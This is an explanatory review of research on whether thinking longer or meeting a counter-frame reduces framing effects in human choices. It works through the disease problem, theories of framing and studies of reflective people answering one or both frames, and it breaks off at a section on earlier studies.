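# Does Deliberation Reduce Framing Effects?

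## What a framing effect is and how it is measured

A framing effect is a difference in people's choices or opinions caused by how a matter is described, or by which side of it the description stresses, when the matter itself has not changed. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science have documented such effects for more than forty years. Deliberation is the obvious remedy to try, whether that means thinking longer, giving reasons, talking it over or hearing the case put the other way. Whether it works depends a good deal on how researchers define framing effects and deliberation in their experiments.

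The best-known example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman gave to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The students, who answered in classrooms, all read that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to combat it. One group of 152 read about the programs in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 in terms of deaths.

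| Version | Sure program | Risky program | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (gain frame) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that none will | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (loss frame) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% | 78% |

The two versions describe the same programs. If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The risky program saves (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure program. Its expected deaths are (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 600) = 400, also the same. Because the expected values are equal, neither choice is wrong. Someone might choose the sure program because they dislike gambling with lives, or the risky one because they cannot accept 400 certain deaths. The result to explain is that a large majority chose the sure program under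 one wording and a large majority chose the risky program under the other.

### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

These answers break the rule of preference invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman stated five years after the disease problem in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They counted two representations as the same problem if the person choosing would see them that way on reflection, and held that the person should then make the same choice under both, even without stopping to reflect.

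So the definition already relies on reflection to establish which descriptions are equivalent, but people who reflect may still choose inconsistently. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported that the inconsistency persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Their conflicting answers puzzled them, and even after rereading the problems, they still wanted to avoid the risk in the "lives saved" version, take it in the "lives lost" version, and be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for this, so it is better read as an observation than as a result, but it suggests that people can recognize two descriptions as equivalent and still feel differently about them.

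Much of what is called framing does not involve equivalent descriptions. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished equivalence frames from emphasis frames, and most later work follows this distinction. Equivalence frames are logically equivalent descriptions, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment, or the two versions of the disease problem. Emphasis frames stress different considerations that both bear on the issue. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a question of free speech or public safety.

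Only equivalence frames can break invariance, because only they hold the content fixed. A person who would allow the rally after hearing about free speech, and ban it after hearing about public safety, has responded to two different reasons. That may show a weakly held opinion. It is no contradiction of the kind the disease problem exposes. (Some researchers doubt that even equivalence frames carry the same information, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things.)

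One might therefore expect reflection to affect the two types differently. With an equivalence frame, a reader of the lives-saved version can subtract 200 from 600 to get the lives-lost version, and anyone who accepts invariance then has a reason to answer both versions the same way. A reader can't derive public safety from free speech in this way. Someone who hears that the rally is about free speech could reasonably think more about free speech and become more convinced by it, which would not reduce the framing effect. They could also reasonably remember public safety unprompted and weigh it against free speech, which would reduce the effect.

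The line between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always easy to draw. In a survey Druckman cites, 36% of Americans would let Communist newspaper reporters into the country to report as they saw fit. The share rose to 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. Druckman classes the result with emphasis framing, although the identical wording suggests equivalence, because the earlier question brings to mind a new consideration, a norm of evenhandedness.

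### The measure

For a choice between a sure and a risky option, the size of the framing effect (FE) is the share of people who take the risk in the loss frame minus the share who take it in the gain frame:

FE = P(risky option | loss frame) − P(risky option | gain frame)

In the 1981 disease problem, 78% of participants chose the risky option when outcomes were described as deaths and 28% when they were described as lives saved, so the framing effect was 50 percentage points. For emphasis frames, the effect is the difference in support for a policy between the two frames.

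"Reflection reduces framing" therefore means that FE is smaller among people who reflect, not that they choose differently on average. Suppose that reflection made the students bolder, so that 38% gambled in the gain frame and 88% in the loss frame. The average share of gamblers would rise from 53% to 63%, but FE would stay at 0.50. If the shares instead moved to 43% and 63%, the average would stay at 53%, but FE would fall to 0.20. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that uses both wordings.

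In real samples, the overall rate of gambling and the size of the framing effect can vary separately. In *Online panels in social science research*, 26.3% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gambled in the gain frame and 59.0% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 33 percentage points. Among attentive members of another panel, the figures were 36.3% and 62.9%, an effect of 27 points. The second group gambled more overall, but the two framing effects did not differ reliably.

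FE also does not depend on which side of 50% the answers fall. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, imagines an experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option in the gain frame and 3 of 30 in the loss frame. Most people gamble in both frames, so the majority preference does not reverse, but FE is still 23 points. This makes FE more useful than majority reversals for studying deliberation, since reflection could weaken the effect of wording without changing which option most people choose.

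FE is the share of people who would move in the usual direction minus the share who would move the opposite way, so an FE of 0.50 does not necessarily mean that half the students were swayed. The 1981 percentages fit a population in which 50% would switch from the safe option to the risky one when the wording changed to deaths and nobody would do the reverse. They fit equally well a population in which 72% would switch in the usual direction and 22% in the other. We can't tell which is right because no student answered both versions.

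In the standard between-subjects design, each person is randomly assigned to see one frame, and the experimenter compares the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person answers under both frames, often with other tasks in between, and the experimenter checks whether the answers agree. This shows which people are inconsistent, which group comparisons cannot do, but people can notice what the experiment is about. Some studies use both measures. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2023) had 43 students make 480 choices each. They compared the share of risky choices by frame and also counted the choices that were inconsistent across frames.

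Studies of whether reflective people resist framing often use two measures. Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a short set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, how much does the pen cost? Twenty cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is ten. The CRT measures whether someone checks their first response, which a person who enjoys thinking might not do. With both measures, researchers test whether framing effects are smaller among high scorers. This comparison is correlational because the researchers don't assign people to be reflective. Kühberger finds no consistent link between framing and questionnaires on thinking style.

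### How large and how reliable the effects are

Meta-analyses usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kühberger estimates the effect in the disease problem at about 0.60, or a gap of roughly 28 percentage points. His evidence includes a 2018 meta-analysis of risky-choice framing, which found 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. It also includes the Many Labs project, which pooled every participating laboratory's result, whatever it showed, and found 0.60. He also cites *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, which varied the stakes, probabilities and layout across a large set of tiny experiments, and reports an average effect of about 26 points.

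The largest single test, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries during the first months of the pandemic. It found a *d* of 0.69, with substantial differences between countries. The same conversion turns the 1981 percentages into a *d* of about 1.2, so the famous result is a poor guide to the size of later effects, which are around half as large. The later effects are stable, though. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, respondents rated the two programs on a six-point scale, with higher numbers favoring the gamble. The loss frame raised the average from 2.85 to 3.84 in the first wave and from 2.83 to 3.76 in the fourth.

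*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) addresses an old objection to the disease problem, that "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four scenarios each, with people, crops, money or animals at stake. In the usual incomplete wording, 23.8% of choices were risky in the gain frame and 47.5% in the loss frame, an FE of 23.7 points. When the options stated both how many would be saved and how many would not, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The effect shrank by more than half, which suggests that much of ordinary risky-choice framing depends on what the description omits. But an effect of about ten points remained in this comparison of 477 people, whereas earlier studies, most of them much smaller, had typically found no effect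 with complete descriptions.

The main source for moral judgments is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The effect size *d* was 0.50 in between-subjects experiments and 0.67 in within-subjects experiments. The two figures are on different scales, so the higher one does not show that framing is stronger when people see both versions. The between-subjects *d* is the mean difference divided by the spread of answers in the sample, while the within-subjects *d* is the mean difference divided by the spread, across people, of the difference between each person's two answers.

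McDonald and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and many results were only just statistically significant. When they filled in 93 presumed missing results, the estimate dropped to 0.22. This is hard to reconcile with Kühberger's 0.60, especially because most of the moral scenarios were the disease problem or variants of it. For the disease problem itself, 0.22 is probably too low. Many Labs avoided selective publication and still found 0.60, whereas the correction depends on assumptions about what the missing studies would have shown. The lower figure deserves more weight for moral scenarios less like the original, because no similar pooled replication supports the published results.

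All these numbers are for equivalence frames, which a minority of framing studies use. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, in which about 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalence frames. A *d* of 0.60 for the disease problem does not measure how far a newspaper moves its readers by writing about free speech instead of public safety.

### Two things called deliberation

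"Deliberation" also has two meanings. It can mean more thought within one frame, as when someone who has read only that 200 people will be saved spends five minutes on the choice or writes down reasons for it. It can also mean exposure to a counter-frame, the opposing description, as when someone reads that 200 people will be saved and then that 400 will die. This second person may not have thought any longer than anyone else. More thought can lead readers to the other frame if they do the subtraction unprompted, but they may instead spend the time finding reasons to save the 200 for certain.

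Experiments often give people both time to think and exposure to another frame. Group discussion can do this because other members may see the matter differently. A within-subjects design shows every participant both frames, whether or not the experimenter meant to study the effect of seeing both. If reflective people give matching answers in such a design, they may simply have noticed that the two versions are equivalent, so their answers don't show what they would have chosen had they seen only one. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky warned that being confident in a choice doesn't guarantee that one would choose the same way under another description. They recommended deliberately framing a decision in more than one way to find out.

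## What theories of framing predict about thinking harder

Whether more thought should weaken a framing effect depends on what causes the effect. If people gamble in the loss frame because the word "die" alarms them, thinking longer might weaken the effect. If they gamble because of how they interpret the options or what they infer from the speaker's wording, thinking longer may leave their choice unchanged or even reinforce it.

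Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, prospect theory, takes no position on this. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Kühberger gives the formula from the 1992 version, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the disease problem comes out like this:

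- Lives saved: the sure program is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and the gamble 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93.
- Lives lost: the sure program is worth −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439, and the gamble 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418.

The calculation gives the sure program the higher value when the reader counts survivors, and the gamble the higher value when the reader counts deaths. This result doesn't depend on how long the reader deliberates, so predicting the effect of deliberation requires a further assumption about how people reach their choices.

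### Fast reactions and slow corrections

Dual-process theory divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, intuitive and effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and logical. In this account of framing, the wording triggers a System 1 reaction, such as attraction to a certain rescue or aversion to certain deaths, and System 2 sometimes overrides it. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) argue against the theory in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, but they state its prediction that people who are good with numbers, or who score high on the CRT, should show less framing. Time pressure should increase framing because it leaves less room for correction.

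A little algebra shows what this prediction requires. Suppose that a share r of participants override their first reaction and the rest follow it. Then

FE = (1 − r) × FE(fast) + r × FE(slow)

where FE(fast) is the framing effect among people who follow their first reaction and FE(slow) is the effect among people who override it. If FE(fast) is 50 points, half the participants override, and those who do so gamble equally often under both wordings, the overall effect falls to 25 points. But if the slow thinkers also differ by 50 points between frames, the overall effect stays at 50 however many of them there are. So it isn't enough for people to replace their first reaction. What they replace it with must not depend on the frame.

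Thinking harder may not reduce framing effects. In the pen-and-notebook problem from the CRT, people can catch the tempting answer with a simple check, because if the pen costs 20 cents, the notebook costs $2.20 and the total is $2.40 instead of the stated $2.20. The disease problem offers no such check. Someone who has read only the lives-saved version can do all the arithmetic and choose the sure program without making a mistake. Any inconsistency is between this answer and the one they would have given to a version they haven't seen. Longer thought may also just turn up more reasons for the option the frame already favors, a possibility that query theory develops by tracing choices to the order in which people think of reasons.

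In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky likened framing effects to perceptual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People can stare at the lines for longer and still misjudge them until they use a ruler, and even then the lines look unequal. Seeing a second description of the same problem is like using the ruler. If the comparison is right, thinking more within one frame should barely reduce the framing effect, while seeing the second frame should let people correct their answers, though they would still feel the frame's pull.

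Reyna and colleagues draw much the same distinction without the illusion. They call it censoring when people notice that two versions match and adjust their answers to be consistent. People can't compare the versions until they see the second one, so censoring should make the framing effect smaller in the problem they answer second. If the effect isn't smaller there, consistent answers need another explanation.

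Readers can also think of the second description on their own, which is why Flusberg and colleagues treat framing as powerful but escapable. This supports the dual-process prediction only if people who think longer do think of it.

Early brain imaging studies, which Kühberger reviews, seemed to support the idea that slow control holds a fast emotion in check. They found more activity in the amygdala, a region often associated with fear, when people chose in line with the frame. When people chose against it, activity rose in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with effortful control. But later work found no direct role for the amygdala. A larger analysis linked frame-consistent choices to activity typical of a resting brain, which looks more like low effort than strong feeling. Kühberger concludes that the imaging evidence is not yet enough to decide between the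 theories.

### Some, none and the gist of the options

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts nearly the opposite. In *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, Reyna and Brainerd (1991) proposed that people prefer to reason with the gist of information, its simple meaning, over its exact details. In the current version of the theory, people encode the options at three levels of precision at once and tend to rely on the simplest level that separates the options.

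The most precise level is the verbatim representation, which contains the exact numbers and a rough sense of expected value. In the disease problem, it gives no reason to prefer either program, because their expected values are equal. Ordinal gist, which contains only whether one quantity is more or less than another, doesn't settle the choice either, because the sure program has a higher chance of saving fewer people and the gamble has a lower chance of saving more.

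That leaves categorical gist, which records only whether there is some of a thing or none. In the gain frame, the sure program becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some people are saved or no one is saved." Saving some is better than saving none, so the sure program looks better. In the loss frame, the sure program becomes "some people die" and the gamble becomes "some people die or no one dies." The preference reverses because the zero outcome is now the good one, and only the gamble offers it. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* explains that zero has such a strong effect because it differs in kind from any other outcome, as the absence of a thing differs from its presence.

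Researchers can test this by deleting parts of the gamble, which is called truncation. Suppose the gamble in the gain frame reads only "a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved," with no mention of the two-thirds chance that nobody will. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that in prospect theory this deletion should change nothing, because an outcome of zero has a value of zero. The sure program is still worth 106 and the gamble 93. In fuzzy-trace theory the framing effect should vanish, because the deletion removes the only "none" in the problem. Both options now mean "some people are saved," and the exact numbers still tie. If researchers instead delete the other half of the gamble, so that it reads "a 2/3 chance that no people will be saved," only the contrast between some and none remains, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts a larger effect.

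DeKay included both deletions in his 2026 experiment with American adults. The sure option kept its usual wording throughout.

| Description of the gamble | Chose risky, gain frame | Chose risky, loss frame | FE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Zero part removed | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Non-zero part removed | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |

This result counts against prospect theory, at least if readers take the descriptions at face value. DeKay points out that the theory doesn't specify what people infer when a description is incomplete. The result supports fuzzy-trace theory, but other theories predict the same pattern. One of them, the explicated valence account, doesn't rely on a contrast between some and none. In this account, a description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions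 both. In the standard gain frame, "200 people will be saved" scores +1 and the full gamble scores 0, so people prefer the sure program. In the loss frame, "400 people will die" scores −1 and the gamble again scores 0, so they prefer the gamble. Removing the zero part of the gamble makes the two options tie in each frame, and removing the non-zero part doubles the difference between them.

The scoring also accounts for a reversal of the usual framing effect in DeKay's data. When the sure program in the gain frame read "400 people will not be saved," 35.2% of choices were risky, compared with 25.5% when the sure program in the loss frame read "200 people will not die." The effect reversed even though the gain frame still referred to saving and the loss frame to dying.

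Neither account, in its usual form, predicts the ten-point effect that DeKay found when he described both sides of every option. He could explain it by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved," even though both are negative. He estimated the size of this difference from the data, and the adjusted model implied that describing both sides would leave an effect about 0.39 times the standard one, close to what he observed. He fitted the estimate after seeing the results, but it also worked on two earlier samples. If he is right, fuzzy-trace theory is correct about the kind of meaning that matters, but its categories are too sharp.

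Reyna and colleagues treat relying on gist as the more advanced way to reason, because it takes experience to see past the details to what an option amounts to. They reject the view that it reflects haste, a shortage of mental resources or a failure to understand the task. They therefore expect framing effects to emerge in childhood as numerical skill grows, and they cite meta-analyses that support this. They also expect adults with good memories and good arithmetic to still show the effects, which is why the team went on to test accountants. Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) tested 86 participants in *Memory reflected in our decisions* and found a pronounced framing effect in people with high working memory capacity, but none in people with low capacity. A sample of that size can't establish much alone, but the result conflicts with the idea that framing effects come from a lack of mental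 capacity.

Exact numbers still matter in fuzzy-trace theory when they favor one option. Reyna and colleagues use an example from the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gist favors the certain million, since the gamble might pay nothing. But the gamble is worth (0.10 × $5 million) + (0.89 × $1 million) = $1.39 million on average, so someone who attends to the numbers has a reason to choose it despite the gist. In the disease problem, the expected values are equal, so calculating them gives no reason to prefer either option, and the choice still depends on the gist. In the earlier formula, FE(slow) can therefore be as large as FE(fast), or larger if reflection makes the gist clearer.

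Different theories may also fit different people. Huizenga and colleagues compared formal versions of prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory, dual-process theory and a hybrid. Reyna (2023), in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, welcomed this work as a major contribution. According to Kühberger, most decision makers in that comparison fitted a hybrid. The average framing effect could therefore barely change when people think harder, even if some people correct themselves and others become more convinced.

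### What a careful listener can infer

The theories so far attribute framing effects to how people process a description. Other explanations start from the fact that somebody chose the description. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other. They are information equivalent if a listener can draw no further relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. Logically equivalent statements can still convey different information through that choice.

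Suppose C is a fact relevant to the choice, and speakers are more likely to use frame A when C is true than when it is false. A listener who hears frame A should then consider C more probable than a listener who hears frame B. The wording is therefore evidence about C, and a listener who ignored it would lose information relevant to the choice.

Sher and McKenzie showed that speakers choose their words this way. They had participants roll a secretly weighted die six times. The die had either one black side and five white ones or the reverse. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. People tend to mention what exceeds their expectations, and listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants started with a full glass and an empty one, and had to pour water from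 one to the other and then set out either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup." Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. A patient whose doctor quotes a treatment's mortality rate rather than its survival rate therefore has some reason to suspect that the mortality is unusually high.

Those experiments concern a single quantity, and the evidence for risky choices is thinner. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programs in the disease problem, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programs to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved. Among those who preferred the gamble, 48% described the sure program that way. A committee member who initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to prefer either program should raise the probability that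 the speaker prefers the sure one to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%, after hearing it described as lives saved. After hearing it described as deaths, the committee member should lower that probability to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%. The wording is therefore a real hint about the speaker's preference, though the speakers usually described the gamble in terms of both saving and dying, unlike the standard problem. Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary.

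If framing effects come from such inferences, reflection could strengthen or weaken them. A listener who wonders why the speaker said "saved" may take the hint more seriously. Similarly, sentences like "girls are as good as boys at math" can lead people to believe that boys are naturally better, and Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that these sentences may mislead people because they can discern the implicit message. But a listener who considers the speaker's motives may also decide to disregard the hint.

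Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested whether people do this in six experiments with 1,211 participants. The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker was competing with the listener instead of cooperating, but it shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the frame. The first result fits information leakage well. The second is harder to explain this way, because a frame the speaker didn't choose reveals nothing about the speaker, so a listener who reasons this way should ignore it. Perhaps the effect shrank under competition because people become wary of anything a rival tells them.

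The psychologist David Mandel argues that sensible readers might give different answers for another reason, which is that they read "at least" into the numbers for the sure program in both versions. On that reading, the sure program in the gain frame saves 200 or more people, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. In the loss frame, 400 or more people die under the sure program, which is worse than the gamble's average of 400. The two groups are then evaluating different programs, and each is choosing the better option. Thinking harder about the choice would not reduce the effect, though reading more closely might, since the problem describes its figures as an exact scientific estimate.

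Mandel tried to remove the ambiguity by adding the word "exactly." Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson summarize his results and report their own replication in *Exactly* (2013). With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure program in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly," the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each condition, so the change could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson used about 98 per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly." Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the same word with 250 of his students, and 63% of those in the gain frame chose the sure program, compared with 25% in the loss frame. Mandel welcomed the replication and published a longer reply.

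When DeKay described the options fully, people could not read "at least" into them, but some framing effect remained there too. He also found that the wording of the gamble affected choices almost twice as much as the wording of the sure program. This conflicts with the ambiguity account, because Mandel had found that people read "at least" into incomplete gambles less often than into incomplete sure options. The ambiguity is probably only one cause of the standard effect.

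### Whether a thoughtful person should resist the frame

On these accounts, whether deliberation should reduce a framing effect depends on whether the effect is an error. If it is a reasonable response to a hint, deliberation that removes it might make people worse at listening.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a person can rationally value one thing differently under two descriptions while knowing they describe the same thing. His example, which Kühberger recounts, is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Sacrificing her would be both obeying the goddess Artemis and murdering his child. Each description gives Agamemnon a different reason, and thinking harder would not make either reason disappear. Kühberger doubts that this defense extends to equivalence frames, since it is much harder to justify preferring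 a project with a 70% chance of success to one with a 30% chance of failure. He seems right, because Agamemnon's descriptions raise different considerations, as emphasis frames do, while "30% failure" adds no consideration to "70% success" unless the wording is itself a hint.

Reyna and colleagues answer the linguistic accounts with experiments in which people who interpreted the two frames as equivalent still showed framing effects. This is a strong reply to Mandel, whose explanation requires people to read different quantities into the two versions. It is a weaker reply to Sher and McKenzie, because a listener can agree that 200 saved and 400 dead are the same outcome and still treat the speaker's choice of wording as advice.

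Research on animals raises a difficulty for both sides. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings' choices showed a framing effect comparable to the human one. No speaker had given the birds a hint, and the gamble never yielded zero pellets, so neither a hint nor a contrast between some and none can explain the result. A reference point can, although changing a bird's expectations by training is very different from changing a word in a sentence.

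The accounts disagree most about a person who thinks for longer and never meets the other frame.

| Account | Source of the effect | More thought within one frame | Meeting the counter-frame too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process theory | A fast reaction to the wording | Weakens the effect | Weakens it further by exposing the inconsistency |
| Illusion comparison | How the description makes the options look | Changes little | Lets people correct their answers, though the pull remains |
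| Fuzzy-trace theory | The contrast between some and none | Changes little, or strengthens the effect | Leads some people to make their answers match |
| Information leakage | A hint in the speaker's choice of words | Depends on whether the listener trusts the speaker | Weakens the effect if one speaker gives both descriptions |
| "At least" reading | Different quantities inferred from the two versions | Changes little unless the reading changes | Removes the effect if the two numbers settle the quantity |
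| Bermúdez's defense | A different reason under each description | Need not weaken the effect | Need not weaken the effect |

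## Reflective people shown one frame or both

Researchers can test whether reflective people resist framing by showing each person one description of a problem or both. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, used each method in a separate study of Princeton University students. They measured need for cognition with the same questionnaire in both studies, which also had two problems in common. The results can therefore be compared more directly than most in this literature, and they suggest different answers.

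### One frame at a time

In Study 1, 365 students answered up to seven problems in an hour-long packet of unrelated tasks. Each student saw only one frame of each problem. Half just marked the option they preferred, and the other half also had to write a brief rationale for each choice. Everyone then filled in the need-for-cognition scale, and LeBoeuf and Shafir split the sample at the median score.

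| Problem | What differed between the frames | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Lives saved or lives lost | 28% gambled in the gain frame, 68% in the loss frame |
| A sure $400 or an even chance of $300 or $500 | Starting sum, which made the outcomes look like gains or losses | 28% gambled with gains, 57% with losses |
| Theater ticket | Having lost a $20 bill or a $20 ticket | 83% would buy a ticket after losing the bill, 63% after losing the ticket |
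| Election | Which candidate stood for the status quo | 57% voted for Carl when he did, 39% when his rival did |
| Cancer treatment | Survival rates or mortality rates | 27% chose radiation given survival rates, 51% given mortality rates |
| Pay | A fall in real wages presented as a nominal raise or a nominal cut | Average fairness 2.79 for the raise and 2.35 for the cut, on a four-point scale |
| Child tax allowance | A benefit for having more children or a surcharge for having fewer | Average support for favoring the poor 0.45 as a benefit and −0.90 as a surcharge, on a scale from −1 to 1 |

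LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the versions of the ticket and election problems differ in slightly more than wording, but they kept both problems because they are standard examples. All seven problems produced a clear framing effect.

If thought weakens framing, these effects should have been smaller among students who enjoy thinking, those who had to explain themselves, or those who did both. This would be an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another factor. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested four interactions for each problem, 28 in all. Only one was statistically significant, and it contradicted the prediction. In the cancer problem, students who wrote a rationale showed a reliable framing effect, while those who only marked a box did not. One interaction in the election problem was nearly significant (p < 0.06). Writing reasons strengthened the framing effect for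 students low in need for cognition and weakened it for those high in it.

Only 21 of the 28 interactions bear on the hypothesis, because the other seven were between justification and need for cognition and didn't involve the frame. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests, which is what they got.

They also gave each student a personal framing score, the share of the student's answers that went the way the frame would predict. Someone whom frames don't influence should score 0.50 on average, because chance decided which frame they saw. The actual mean was 0.63. That sounds modest, but for a choice between two options, with equal numbers in each frame, the expected score is

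1/2 + FE/2

so a mean of 0.63 corresponds to a framing effect of 26 points, which is also the average across the five two-option problems in the table. The correlation between this score and need for cognition was 0.02. Students who said they loved hard thinking followed the frame as often as students who said they avoided it.

### Both frames, fifty minutes apart

In Study 2, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease and election problems. About 50 minutes of other tasks separated the disease versions, and about 25 minutes separated the election versions. They changed the names of the programs and candidates between versions so that students wouldn't recognize a problem by a repeated name.

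Need for cognition did matter when students saw both frames. On the disease problem, 79% of the students high in need for cognition chose the same program both times, compared with 65% of those low in it. On the election problem, the figures were 68% and 56%. In the high group, 52% were consistent on both problems, compared with a third of the low group.

Students' first answers show that the reflective ones had not seen through the frames. Among students whose first version of the disease problem described lives saved, 25% gambled, compared with 57% of those whose first version described lives lost. Neither this 32-point effect nor the 16-point effect in the election problem was smaller among students high in need for cognition.

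Consistency measures whether the second answer matches the first, but the frame has already influenced the first answer. Suppose a student reads about lives saved and chooses the sure program, then recognizes the problem when it is described in terms of deaths and chooses the sure program again. She counts as consistent. If she had read about deaths first, she might have gambled both times and still counted as consistent. In both cases, the wording she read first determined her answers.

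The published percentages show how much of this went on. On the disease problem, 28% of students changed their answer between versions. Three quarters of these, or 21% of the whole sample, switched in the usual direction, and the remaining 7% switched the other way. The framing effect over both answers was therefore 21 − 7 = 14 points. Because equal numbers started with each version, this figure is the average of the effect in first answers and the effect in second answers:

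14 = (32 + FE(second)) / 2, which gives FE(second) ≈ −4

If the students had answered the second version as though they had never seen the first, FE(second) would have been about 32 again. If they had all repeated their first choice, it would have been −32, because the people now reading about deaths would be repeating choices they had made when reading about lives saved. The actual figure was roughly halfway between the two. The same calculation gives about −5 for the election problem, compared with 16 in the first answers. This fits the censoring that Reyna and colleagues describe.

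Noticing the match may not fully explain why the high group did better. Among students who changed their answers, the split between usual and reverse switches was about the same in both groups. The reflective students must therefore also have made fewer reverse switches, which look more like carelessness or indifference than framing. Some of their extra consistency could come from answering less haphazardly.

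### Both frames on one page

An experiment by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, made the second frame much easier to notice. They recruited 1,846 people to answer both frames of 12 problems over two sessions at least a day apart. The problems covered six types of framing, including gains versus losses. In one problem, participants read that a man who loves desserts gets either 80% of his calories from other foods or 20% from desserts, then judge how healthy he is.

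In the "opaque" condition, people answered one frame of every problem on each day. In the "transparent" condition, they saw both frames of a problem together, with half the problems on each day. Lawson and colleagues crossed these conditions with decision speed by making some participants decide fast, making others decide slowly, and putting no constraint on a control group's speed.

People were more consistent when they saw both frames together and when they had more time, but the effect of time was mostly due to rushing making people less consistent. When both frames were visible, the fast group was less consistent than the control group, which worked at its own pace. When the frames were shown on different days, the fast and slow groups differed from each other, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The slow group was never more consistent than the control group. The poster's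 subtitle, "Deliberative thinking increases consistency across frames," is therefore accurate only in comparison with people who were rushed.

A separate study varied which frame came first on the page. When the gain frame came first, more people chose the certain option under both descriptions. Anyone who had combined the two descriptions should have made the same choice in either order. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the first frame they read and then made their second response agree with it. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students had apparently done something similar after fifty minutes, but the people in this study didn't have to remember anything.

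People with higher CRT scores were more consistent, and their advantage was larger when both frames were visible. Numerate people were also more consistent, but their advantage was about the same in both conditions. This fits the idea that the CRT captures a habit of checking, since checking is more useful when people can compare the two frames. High CRT scorers still had some advantage when they saw the frames on different days. They may have remembered the earlier version, or their preferences may have been steadier already, but we can't tell which from consistency scores.

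### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

Before 2003, many researchers took it as established that thoughtful people resist framing. One source of this belief was *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects* (Smith and Levin, 1996), which used a money problem in one experiment and a medical problem in another. Smith and Levin showed each participant one frame, as LeBoeuf and Shafir did in Study 1, and found framing effects only in people low in need for cognition.

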